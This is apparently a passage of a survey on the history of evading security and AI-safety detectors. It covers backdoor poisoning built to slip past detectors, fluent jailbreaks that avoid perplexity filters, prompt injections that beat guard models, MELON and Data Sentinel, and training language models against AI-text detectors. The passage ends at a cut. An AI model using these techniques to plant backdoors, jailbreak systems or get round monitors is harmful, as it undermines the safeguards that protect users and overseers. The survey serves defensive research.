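The rebuttal was online in February 2018, before the conference met. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, dates it to three months after the conference, when a second conference published it. The delay between publication and evasion had been six years for Forrest's system-call detector and two for PAYL, but by 2018 it had almost disappeared.

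In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defenses from three top conferences, several of them detectors, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what its designers had claimed. Most offered no improvement over an undefended classifier. The team contacted all the designers, and all but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

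These attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. One of the thirteen defenses deliberately hid its gradients, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown that doing so gives little protection. A designer's failure to evade their own detector is therefore weak evidence that others will fail.

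Publication probably mattered more here than in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues looked for possible weak points in each paper, then studied the source code, which all thirteen groups had released or supplied on request. No single attack would have worked against every defense, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. An attacker without the papers or the code would have lacked most of this information, though the team didn't test how well such an attacker would do.

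### Looking for poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere while a classifier is being trained. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data, each with a wrong label and a mark called the trigger. In one well-known demonstration, the examples were images of stop signs with a small sticker, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained classifier works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

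Between November 2018 and February 2019, three groups published detectors for such attacks. The one in Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, uses embeddings. For each label, it collects the embeddings of all training examples and finds the direction in which they vary most. The detection statistic for example i is

τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

Here Rᵢ is the example's embedding, R̄ is the average embedding for that label, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The score is the squared distance from the average along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the classifier again.

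CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each label, and 250 poisoned ones were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The detector found many of the poisoned images, often all of them. After retraining, images with the trigger fooled the classifier hardly more often than they would fool one trained without poisoned data.

Tran and colleagues described the signal as a property of all known backdoor attacks. They also proved that the method works if the poisoned and clean examples differ enough on average. The squared distance between the two averages must be at least

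6σ² / ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction and ε is the poisoned share. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. The detector may also work when the gap is smaller, but the proof doesn't cover that. Nor does it show that a backdoor has to create such a gap in the first place.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. A classifier recognizes a real speed limit sign by its usual features, but it recognizes a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The embeddings should therefore form two groups. The method splits the examples with each label into two groups and checks whether one looks suspicious, for example because it is much smaller. In tests on digits, traffic signs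 and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different group from the legitimate ones. IBM's open-source security toolbox includes the method.

The third detector checks images that arrive after the classifier is in use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with several others and computes the entropy of the classifier's predictions. Blending a normal image with a random one usually changes the prediction, so the entropy is high. A strong trigger produces the same prediction whatever the rest of the image contains, so the entropy is low. The dropout detector instead looked for predictions that vary too much, because predictions on adversarial examples change easily. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of the images with a trigger, and in most tests it made no errors.

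Unlike most designers at the time, Gao and colleagues also published a way to defeat their own statistic. They built a backdoor that still worked 99.95% of the time but gave clean and triggered images similar entropy, so no threshold could separate them. However, the entropy of clean images was now always above 3 bits, close to the maximum of about 3.3 for ten labels, so a defender who tried the classifier on clean images would notice that something was wrong. Gao and colleagues also warned that STRIP might miss triggers that work only on certain kinds of images, and they left such triggers outside the scope of their defense.

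### Attacks without the signal

Each of the three detectors assumed that a working backdoor produces a certain side effect. Other researchers then tested whether it has to.

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) presented an attack that evaded the first two detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, within six months of their publication. The attacker trains a classifier to keep its backdoor while making the embeddings of clean and poisoned images hard to tell apart. Both detectors worked nearly perfectly against an ordinary backdoor, which succeeded less than 2% of the time after the defender removed the suspicious examples and retrained. The new attack still succeeded 90 to 97% of the time after filtering by spectral signatures and 74 to 96% after activation clustering. Because the same attack worked against both, the attacker needed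 to know only that detectors use embeddings, not how each one computes its score.

However, Tan and Shokri gave the attacker control over the training itself. Both detectors were designed for an attacker who can tamper with the data but not with the training, so the claims made for them still held within those limits.

That changed in 2022 with *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, by Qi, Xie and colleagues. They first confirmed that six known attacks, from the classic to the most advanced, all separated poisoned from clean images in the embeddings. They then designed two attacks that required control of only a small part of the training data. They tested the two detectors from 2018 and two newer ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, which look for the same separation with better statistics. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled images in the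 training data.

| Detector | Poisoned images removed, six known attacks | Poisoned images removed, two new attacks | Success of the new attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54 to 98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0 to 100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
| SCAn | 0 to 100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 98% |
| SPECTRE | 96 to 100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

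The difference was clearest for SPECTRE, which removed nearly all the poisoned images planted by the known attacks and almost none of those planted by the new ones. Activation clustering removed no poisoned images for two of the six known attacks, whose designers had not been trying to evade it in this test.

The disguise made the attack less effective. With no detector in place, the first new attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 89% for the older attack on which Qi and colleagues had based it. When they strengthened one part of the disguise, success fell as low as 57%. The attacker also had to limit the number of poisoned images, because with 1,000 instead of 150, the signal returned and the detectors worked much better. So the detectors still limit how much an attacker can poison, even if they can't rule out a backdoor.

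Later attacks also evaded STRIP. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that changes a classifier's parameters while it is running. It kept the entropy at its normal level for both clean and triggered images, removing the abnormality that had exposed Gao and colleagues' own attack. On MNIST, the backdoor worked 95.2% of the time, down from 100.0% without the entropy evasion, and accuracy on clean images fell from 99.1% to 97.4%. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes another attack that left the entropy looking normal, though that test covered only 20 images.

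Sometimes the signal a detector looks for was missing for other reasons. The attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) keeps the trigger out of the training images so that people don't notice it. Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers gave the detector the label to examine. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering has trouble when the trigger is as small as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines triggers that exist in classifiers nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering could not tell images with these triggers from clean ones.

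These results all suggest that the detectors relied on signals that accompanied the known attacks but weren't necessary for them to succeed. An adversarial example works if the classifier gets it wrong and people don't notice the change. A backdoor works if the trigger changes the classifier's answer and the classifier otherwise behaves normally. Before the detectors existed, attackers had no reason to avoid leaving other traces, so their methods left many.

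One detector looked for attacks by measuring minor patterns in MNIST images. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked because MNIST digits have an almost perfectly black border, which attacks happened to disturb slightly even though changing it did not help fool the classifier. The signal disappeared on CIFAR-10, where the photos have no such border.

Evasion was harder when the detector relied on a signal connected to the attack's purpose. To get past dropout, an adversarial example has to fool many slightly different versions of the network at once, so it required more distortion than fooling a single network. The perplexity filter that Jain and colleagues tested made evasion harder for a similar reason, since the automated searches of the time had difficulty finding jailbreaks written in normal prose. But designers could learn whether a signal was of this kind only by testing it against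 an attacker's best effort, and they usually had only their own attempts to go on.

Defenders kept using the published signals. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes the 2018 method for models that work with program code. Continuing to use a published signal is reasonable if many attackers are careless or unaware of the detector.

### Robust training and mathematical guarantees

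Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined held up. Both used adversarial training, in which the designer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This method has no separate detection statistic to evade, and the designers' claims already assumed an attacker who knows everything about the defense.

The claims were also modest. Under the strongest attack, the better of the two classifiers still labeled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each color value by up to 3% of its range. An ordinary classifier labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly and close to none under such an attack. Athalye and colleagues added that adversarial training was hard to scale up to larger images and gave only limited protection against other kinds of alteration. Combining it with a second defense often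 weakened the protection. One such combination was reported to have 80% accuracy, but its true accuracy was 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee, typically that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. The guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, so publishing the method gives an attacker no way around it. Athalye and colleagues left two such defenses out of their study for this reason. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or changes of a different kind.

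A correct proof may also not apply to a detector in practice. One of the ten detectors from 2017 tests whole sets of images, using a statistic that in theory detects any difference between them. The exact version takes far too long to compute, so its designers used an approximation, which could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial examples from natural photos. The proof for spectral signatures was also correct, but Qi and colleagues evaded the detector by making its main assumption false.

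### Classifiers with a secret key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, doubted that any defense could survive an attacker who knows everything about it. Defenders usually had no information that attackers lacked, so they proposed giving defenders a secret key, following Kerckhoffs's principle. The key determines how the system scrambles each image before classifying it. In the simplest version, the key is a random reordering of the pixels. The designer trains the classifier on images scrambled in the same way. Each self-driving car, for example, could have its own key, but someone would then have to train a separate classifier for every car.

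This defense is a classifier rather than a detector, but it follows the same reasoning as the keyed intrusion detectors Anagram and KIDS. Its key stays the same, unlike the settings in the random resizing that Athalye and colleagues defeated. An attacker who knows the range of random settings can look for an image that works under most of them, but the pixels of an image can be rearranged in far too many ways for that approach to work.

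Taran and colleagues reported that the design resisted two standard attacks on MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images, but neither attack was meant to find the key. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the design and the training data and can see the classifier's answer for any input, but can't look inside the system. They acknowledged that finding the key would be easy if the attacker could see the scrambled image. The classifier would therefore have to run on a protected server or chip, so the design would not suit detectors like Chrome's and Cylance's, which ran on machines that the attacker controlled.

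This classifier's answers may also be a weakness. Attackers recovered the keys of Anagram and KIDS by sending inputs and watching the responses, and this classifier answers every query. Whether its answers reveal enough about the key depends on the design, and can't be determined from two attacks that didn't involve trying to learn it.

### Which defenses researchers choose to break

By 2020, breaking published defenses had become an established kind of research with its own methods and norms. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked more detectors with help from their designers, who answered questions about the defenses and shared their code.

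Papers that attack a single defense are poor evidence of how often defenses fail, because failed attempts rarely lead to a paper. The studies of closed commercial detectors have the same problem. The three large studies are better evidence because the researchers chose what to attack before they knew the outcome. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on the subject, Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defense from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all thirteen defenses they had originally chosen. Altogether, they defeated 30 of 32 defenses at least partly.

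That figure doesn't apply to published defenses in general. Most of the 32 defenses protected classifiers of small images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. The researchers also gave themselves full knowledge of each defense and as much computing time as they needed, and they left out defenses with proofs of robustness.

The way conferences choose papers may also have raised the failure rate. Poor testing makes a defense look more impressive, so reviewers who favor impressive results will tend to accept papers with flawed tests. One of the two defenses that survived the 2018 study had a reported accuracy of only 16% under attack, much lower than its competitors. Athalye and colleagues explained that the number was lower because its designers had tested it with a strong attack.

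Other researchers have less reason to attack a defense once it has survived a well-known study, and many defenses are never attacked. Athalye and colleagues observed that an attacker needs to find only one way around a defense to show that it fails, while the defender has to show that there is none. Failed attacks would be useful evidence for the defender, but most go unrecorded, so outsiders can't tell a defense that has resisted many attacks from one that nobody has tried to break.

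## 2023 to 2026: perplexity as a sign of machine-written text and jailbreak prompts

In 2023 defenders began to use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, to detect both jailbreak prompts and machine-written text. Jailbreak filters flag prompts whose perplexity is too high, while detectors of machine-written text flag essays whose perplexity is too low. Most of the evidence on jailbreak filters comes from researchers, but companies openly sell tools for evading the text detectors.

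### Why automated jailbreaks were gibberish

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, in ordinary language. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues published a program that finds them automatically. It attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps replacing tokens with others that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't favor readable text, and most strings of tokens are nonsense, so the result is nearly always nonsense. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the attacker couldn't see.

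A month later, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, proposed detecting the attacks by their gibberish. They used the published program to generate 1,407 attack prompts and computed each prompt's perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some leftovers from the program's starting point.

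They then scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Most had low perplexity, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. These prompts were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, but 1,045 if the last word is misspelled as "goodd". The best single threshold Alon and Kamfonas found was about 1,000, so this one typo would have triggered the filter.

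Automated attacks are long because of the added string, while many of the odd but harmless prompts were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length, which they said resolved the false alarms. It caught 355 of 359 automated attacks in their test data. They also reported that it missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

### Attacks adjusted for perplexity

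In September 2023 Jain and colleagues reported a mostly unsuccessful attack on a detector, a kind of result that usually goes unrecorded. Prompts adjusted to lower their perplexity almost always passed a plain filter, which scores the whole prompt, but only 20% passed a windowed filter, which checks short stretches. The adjusted attacks also worked only about as well as making the same request without an attack. A more successful variation worked 52% of the time, and 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter, so at most about a third of attempts could have both worked and escaped detection.

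The filter's false alarm rate depended on which language model computed the perplexity. The windowed version flagged 2.5% of ordinary prompts with one model and 16% with another. Jain and colleagues wrote that dropping one harmless request in ten was untenable, and suggested that a high score trigger further checks instead of a refusal.

The idea of lowering perplexity was older than either filter. Alon and Kamfonas had found a 2020 paper that did it to make attacks on grammar-analysis software more fluent. When they published their filter, they warned that it would be no use against text as fluent as a person's. Lyda and Hamrock had likewise warned of evasion when they published their entropy defense.

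*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2024, already covers fluent automated attacks, so researchers developed them less than 11 months after the first filter. The survey says these attacks drew attention because many defenses filter out prompts with high perplexity. This is unusually direct evidence that a published statistic influenced what attackers worked on, though these attackers were researchers.

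*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) likewise calls perplexity "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy", because perplexity filters had become an established defense. It adds that many jailbreak methods already satisfy it implicitly.

### The August 2026 audit

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defenses, including a perplexity filter, against jailbreaks written in fluent language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit, Discord and academic papers, and added some of their own. Many of the prompts wrap a harmful request in a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. They ran the prompts on six mid-sized open models and scored every combination at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records.

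The perplexity filter detected nothing at any threshold. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of the records (11.5%), all of which passed the filter. A separate rule in the same software, based on token ratios, stopped another 803 records, but none of them had a perplexity above the threshold, and the team did not count them as detections.

The 3,000 records cover 600 combinations of prompt and model, so the 346 successes count some jailbreaks more than once. By the paper's success rates, about three quarters of the successes were against IBM's Granite 4.1, which complied with 56 of the 100 prompts when it had no defense. Four of the six models refused every prompt without a defense.

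Pratap and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know which defense is in place, and they did not optimize any prompts to get past the filter. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported in 2023 that hand-written jailbreaks have about the same perplexity as ordinary text. At least part of the filter's failure in 2026 was therefore not caused by its publication, because a role-play prompt in normal English evades the filter even if the person who wrote it has never heard of the filter.

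The audit also didn't include the gibberish attacks the filter was designed to catch. Pratap and colleagues accept that the filter works against those, and call the result a failure of deployment rather than design. They also say that no change of threshold could help, because the jailbreaks scored no higher than harmless prompts. They don't give a false positive rate for the filter.

### Low perplexity as a sign of machine-written text

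A language model tends to produce words to which it assigns a high probability, so a chatbot's text usually has low perplexity when a similar model scores it. People choose less predictable words, and several detectors of machine-written text rely on this difference. The best known was GPTZero, which had half a million users within a week of its release in January 2023.

GPTZero's founder, Tian, explained the method to the public in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. It uses perplexity and burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies over a document. Chatbot text is fairly even in its predictability, while people mix plain sentences with surprising ones. Tian gives a rough threshold of 85, above which a text is more likely than not to come from a person, and adds that dozens of other detectors, including ZeroGPT, Copyleaks and Originality, mainly use the same methods.

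On May 1, 2023, about four months after GPTZero's release, Langara College's *AI detection tool testing initial results* (2023) reported that small edits lowered a detector's score, and explained the effect in terms of perplexity and burstiness. The college's staff were testing whether they could trust the tool, but students could have made the same discovery, because free detectors show their scores to anyone who pastes in a text.

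Evaders also didn't need a detector's maker to explain how the detector worked. In *DUPE* (2024), researchers compared ZeroGPT's scores for human essays with the essays' perplexity. The correlation was −0.60, so they suspected that the detector relied largely on perplexity. They knew to check perplexity, though, because it was already a familiar idea in the field.

GPTZero later changed its method, though it is unclear when. According to the July 2026 version of its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company dropped both statistics in autumn 2023, when it moved to a deep-learning system. In September 2025, the same page still said that the detector used them. If the newer version is right, the public description was wrong for about two years, and anyone who relied on it to evade the detector was using outdated information. The company doesn't mention evasion as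 a reason for the change.

False accusations were another reason to give up perplexity. A research guide from Gonzaga University warns that perplexity detectors are more likely to falsely accuse people writing in a second language, because these writers tend to use simpler, more predictable wording. The cutoff for essays, like the threshold in a jailbreak filter, can be made only slightly stricter before it produces false positives.

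### Tools that rewrite text

Companies now sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors classify it as human. *DAMAGE* (2025) surveyed 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that some were language models instructed or further trained to write more like a person. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing market for humanizers.

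Ordinary people pay for products that evade detectors of machine-written text, whereas criminals may never have bothered to evade PDFrate or PAYL. The sellers could have read GPTZero's public explanation of its method, but they probably didn't need it, because they can test each version of a product against the detectors and keep the changes that lower its scores.

*Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can train a language model to evade a detector using only the detector's scores. The researchers had a model write two continuations of the same opening, used a detector's scores to pick the more human-looking one, and trained the model to prefer it. After thousands of such comparisons, the model produced text that was hard for the detector to recognize as machine-written, with no separate rewriting step. Nicks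 and colleagues had presented a first version of the paper at a workshop in 2023, the year GPTZero appeared.

The table shows how well several detectors could tell the model's text from human text before and after the model trained against them. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a more suspicious score than a random human-written one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

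| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability (a form of perplexity) | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| DetectGPT, which measures the effect of slight rewording | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Originality (commercial) | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Winston AI (commercial) | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Sapling (commercial) | 0.75 | 0.74 |

After the training, the perplexity detector did worse than guessing, so it usually rated the machine's text as more human than text written by people. The paper gives conflicting results for GPTZero. One table shows its score unchanged at 0.57, and another shows a score of 0.16.

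Training a model to evade a detector took less than a day, and fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for a strong effect. For the commercial detectors, those queries typically cost less than $150. The quality of the text suffered little, although human judges may have found it slightly worse. When Nicks and colleagues pushed the training too far, the model evaded GPTZero even better but wrote nonsense.

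They also tested Originality on creative writing, a task closer to the classroom. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, Originality caught 89% of the original model's stories. It caught 32% after the model had been trained for two hours, and 23% after a second round of training. Vanderbilt University considered a 1% false positive rate high enough to switch off its own detector in 2023.

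This attack needs only a score, so hiding the method would not have stopped it. Hiding the score might not have stopped it either, because a model trained only against OpenAI's public classifier reduced Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69 without querying Originality. Training against plain perplexity transferred much less well, and OpenAI's classifier detected the resulting text as easily as before. Similarly, attacks that exploited the exact weights of Chrome's phishing filter did nothing against TrafficLight.

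Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on detectors of machine-written text, because an attacker can train against any new one in the same way. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) used the same kind of training on other models. Detectors lost between 5 and 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text.

### Measurements from 2026

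In a study from August 2026, Karr and colleagues measured how a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, affects two leading detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of 642 academic abstracts in three ways, then ran everything through the humanizer. About half of the abstracts dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them, and neither detector flagged any of these originals.

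| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Abstracts that the AI had only polished, flagged | 64 to 80% | 38 to 49% |
| All AI versions missed, before the humanizer | 14 to 19% | 38 to 44% |
| All AI versions missed, after the humanizer | 97 to 99% | 96% |

An author who asked a chatbot to polish an abstract was therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who had it write the whole text and then used the humanizer. GPTZero said it had stopped using perplexity years earlier, so replacing the published statistic did not protect it from the humanizer. Karr and colleagues could not determine how the humanizer works and did not check whether the abstracts kept their meaning.

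In November, *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined both evasion and accuracy for 11 commercial humanizers. It used a public leaderboard on which seven commercial detectors estimate how likely each rewritten text is to be human. The averages ranged from 96% for the best tool to 13% for the worst, Undetectable AI. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and possibly different versions of the tool, so they don't contradict each other. But a tool that almost always gets past two detectors can evidently do badly against others.

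Humanizers also introduce errors. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35 to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most changes were to words in quotation marks, many of which were sample phrases rather than real quotations. Still, ten of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number or name in at least a fifth of the texts. A student may not mind, but someone who publishes the result could spread false information.

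*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports experiments with Mistral models in which rewriting often made the machine signal stronger. Rewriting can also make detectors more likely to flag human writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set thresholds so that detectors flagged 1% of untouched human texts. Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, then flagged 14% of paraphrased human texts of the same kind.

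Detectors based on perplexity can fail even when no one is trying to evade them. Wang and colleagues told two models from 2026 to rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in the typical style of a chatbot. Binoculars and a related detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. The sample was small, and official prose may be unusually predictable. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, ARB, in which the same two detectors caught 91 to 94% of text that a model had written from scratch but only 15 to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. The detectors may therefore still catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged.

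The best detector in Wang and colleagues' test was Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible answers. The team gave it each text and asked who had produced it, instead of using a hand-designed statistic. Its AUROC was 0.94 on AI rewrites of 92 government passages, and 0.86 after an open humanizer had reworked them. At a threshold of 50%, however, it classified 24% of the human originals as AI. The team did not test it against an adaptive attack.

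## 2024 to 2026: detectors that use internal signals or trained guard models

A perplexity filter measures only how unusual a prompt's text is, so it misses attacks written in normal language. Newer detectors measure how a language model reacts to the text, or use a guard model, a separate classifier trained to recognize attacks. Many look for prompt injections as well as jailbreaks, because language models now read email and web pages for their users and can act on instructions they find there.

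### What the newer detectors measure

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, often 30 or more, and each layer produces a new embedding for every token. Researchers call the numbers in these embeddings activations. Many detectors use only the activations for the last token, which reflect the whole prompt.

HiddenDetect, for example, compares them with a "refusal vector", a list of numbers that represents typical refusals such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". It uses the cosine similarity

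s = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

where h is the prompt's activations in one layer and r is the refusal vector. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With two numbers instead of thousands, activations of (3, 4) and a refusal vector of (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. HiddenDetect flags a prompt if the similarity in certain layers is too high. The idea is that a jailbreak can set off part of the model's usual reaction to a harmful request even if the model then complies.

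Another internal signal is attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. AttentionTracker flags a text if the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to an instruction inside the text. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Zou behind the 2023 jailbreak program) tested it on injections that nobody had adapted to evade it, and it missed 55% of them on average. It flagged almost none of the harmless short texts but 98 to 99% of the harmless long ones, which made it unusable on long documents.

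A detector can also compute the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, much as STRIP did for image classifiers. A guard model's score is usually the probability that a text is an attack. Developers train the guard model on examples instead of choosing a signal by hand, so even they may not know exactly what it responds to.

### Guard models in the twelve-defense study

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defenses, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They searched for attacks in four ways: following gradients, rewarding a language model for writing attacks that work, having a language model revise the most promising attempts, and asking people to write attacks.

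Six of the defenses had no detector. Three added instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, and the other three trained the model to resist known attacks. Automated attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of the six, including MetaSecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks.

Another four were guard models. The team tested them in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an assistant handles things like email, travel bookings and chat messages, some of which contain hidden instructions. The attack program could make up to 800 attempts per scenario and received the guard model's score and verdict after each one. The table shows the results for two assistants, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

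| Guard model | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 90% | 56% | 59% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, only PIGuard brought the success rate below 90%, but the assistant then completed about half as many of its ordinary tasks. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, without a guard model, reduced successful attacks almost as much as PIGuard did. The team left out some scenarios in which Protect AI had made the attack impossible, so the 81% for Protect AI doesn't mean that it helped attackers. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a guard model could not flag them without also flagging many more harmless messages.

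Model Armor is the only one of the 12 defenses whose design is secret. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did no better than Protect AI's detector, which anyone can download, and worse than PIGuard. With GPT-5 Mini, it did better than both Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard. One closed product can't show how much secrecy helps in general, but here the attack program didn't require details of the design because it had access to the score. Nasr and colleagues did not test how much harder the attack would have been without the score.

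Guard models also miss many attacks that nobody designed to evade them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested Protect AI's detector and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then keeping that threshold for other kinds of attack. The three detectors missed 1 to 14% of jailbreak prompts. But they missed 69%, 69% and 97% of instructions placed in documents to do something odd but harmless-sounding, such as answering in code. The detectors mostly responded to harmful content, which these instructions lacked.

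Biswas emphasizes that when the detectors missed an attack, they put the probability that it was one at 1% or less on average. This is partly because the thresholds were so low that any attack scoring above 3% counted as caught. It is more worrying that the missed injections worked about as often as the caught ones when Biswas tried both on two small open models.

### What it was worth to know about MELON

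Nasr and colleagues tested a defense called MELON with and without giving the attack program information about it. MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarize what the assistant has read. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The method relies on attackers not knowing about the substitute request.

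The comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Attacker | Success with no defense | Success against MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a standard attack without changing it | 35% | 23% |
| Searches, but knows nothing about MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Searches, and knows MELON's paper and code | Not applicable | 95% |

The search raised the success rate against MELON from 23% to 76%, even though the attacker didn't know about the defense. Knowing about MELON raised it by another 19 percentage points, to 95%. MELON therefore stopped about one attack in four when the attacker didn't know about it, and one in twenty when the attacker did. Disclosure removed most of the little protection that remained, but the search had the larger effect.

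This is one of the few direct measurements of how much disclosure helps an attacker, but it covers only one defense on one model, in 80 scenarios. The attacker received the paper and the code together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The attacker without this knowledge could still make hundreds of attempts and see how the assistant responded. An attacker who has to send a real email and gets no response would be much worse off, and might depend more on published information.

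Data Sentinel also relies on something the attacker doesn't know. It gives a second model a secret key and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably overridden its instructions. The designers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no injections, including some they had adapted to evade it. Nasr and colleagues gave a language model the Data Sentinel paper's description of the method and rewarded it for injections that got past the check and still worked. These injections evaded Data Sentinel in every case, and the assistant it was protecting did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense.

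Data Sentinel uses its key only to check whether the second model still follows instructions, so an injection passes if that model can still repeat the key when told to. The attacker therefore did not have to discover the key. In the intrusion detectors Anagram and KIDS, attackers had to recover the key first because it determined how the detector measured its input. Data Sentinel and MELON both appeared at conferences in 2025, so the published evasions followed within months.

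### What the human contest added

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions and see whether an attack had worked, but they didn't know which defenses they might be facing. They still produced 69 successful injections against MELON and hundreds against guard models. In the 29 scenarios that both entrants and the search program attempted, at least one entrant succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the entrants, because many people attempted each scenario and the program had only one run. The best entrant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

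So people could beat these defenses without reading about them if they could practice on the system and see the results. The contest doesn't show how much faster they would have been with the papers, since no group of entrants had them.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a less reliable measure. For five of six models, it was higher with PromptGuard than without it, and in one case it rose from 9% to 24%. A guard model can hardly make an attack work better. More likely, the two challenges attracted different entrants, or some entrants kept resubmitting shorter versions of a successful attack because shorter attacks earned more points. MELON's apparent success is uncertain for the same reasons, although the share fell for five of six models, in one case from 11% to 0.4%.

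Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that make the assistant plan its actions before it reads untrusted material. Their attack would have failed against these defenses in most scenarios, because hidden instructions could not change a plan already made. These defenses have no detection statistic to evade, but they work only for tasks the assistant can plan in advance.

### Activation detectors against adaptive attacks

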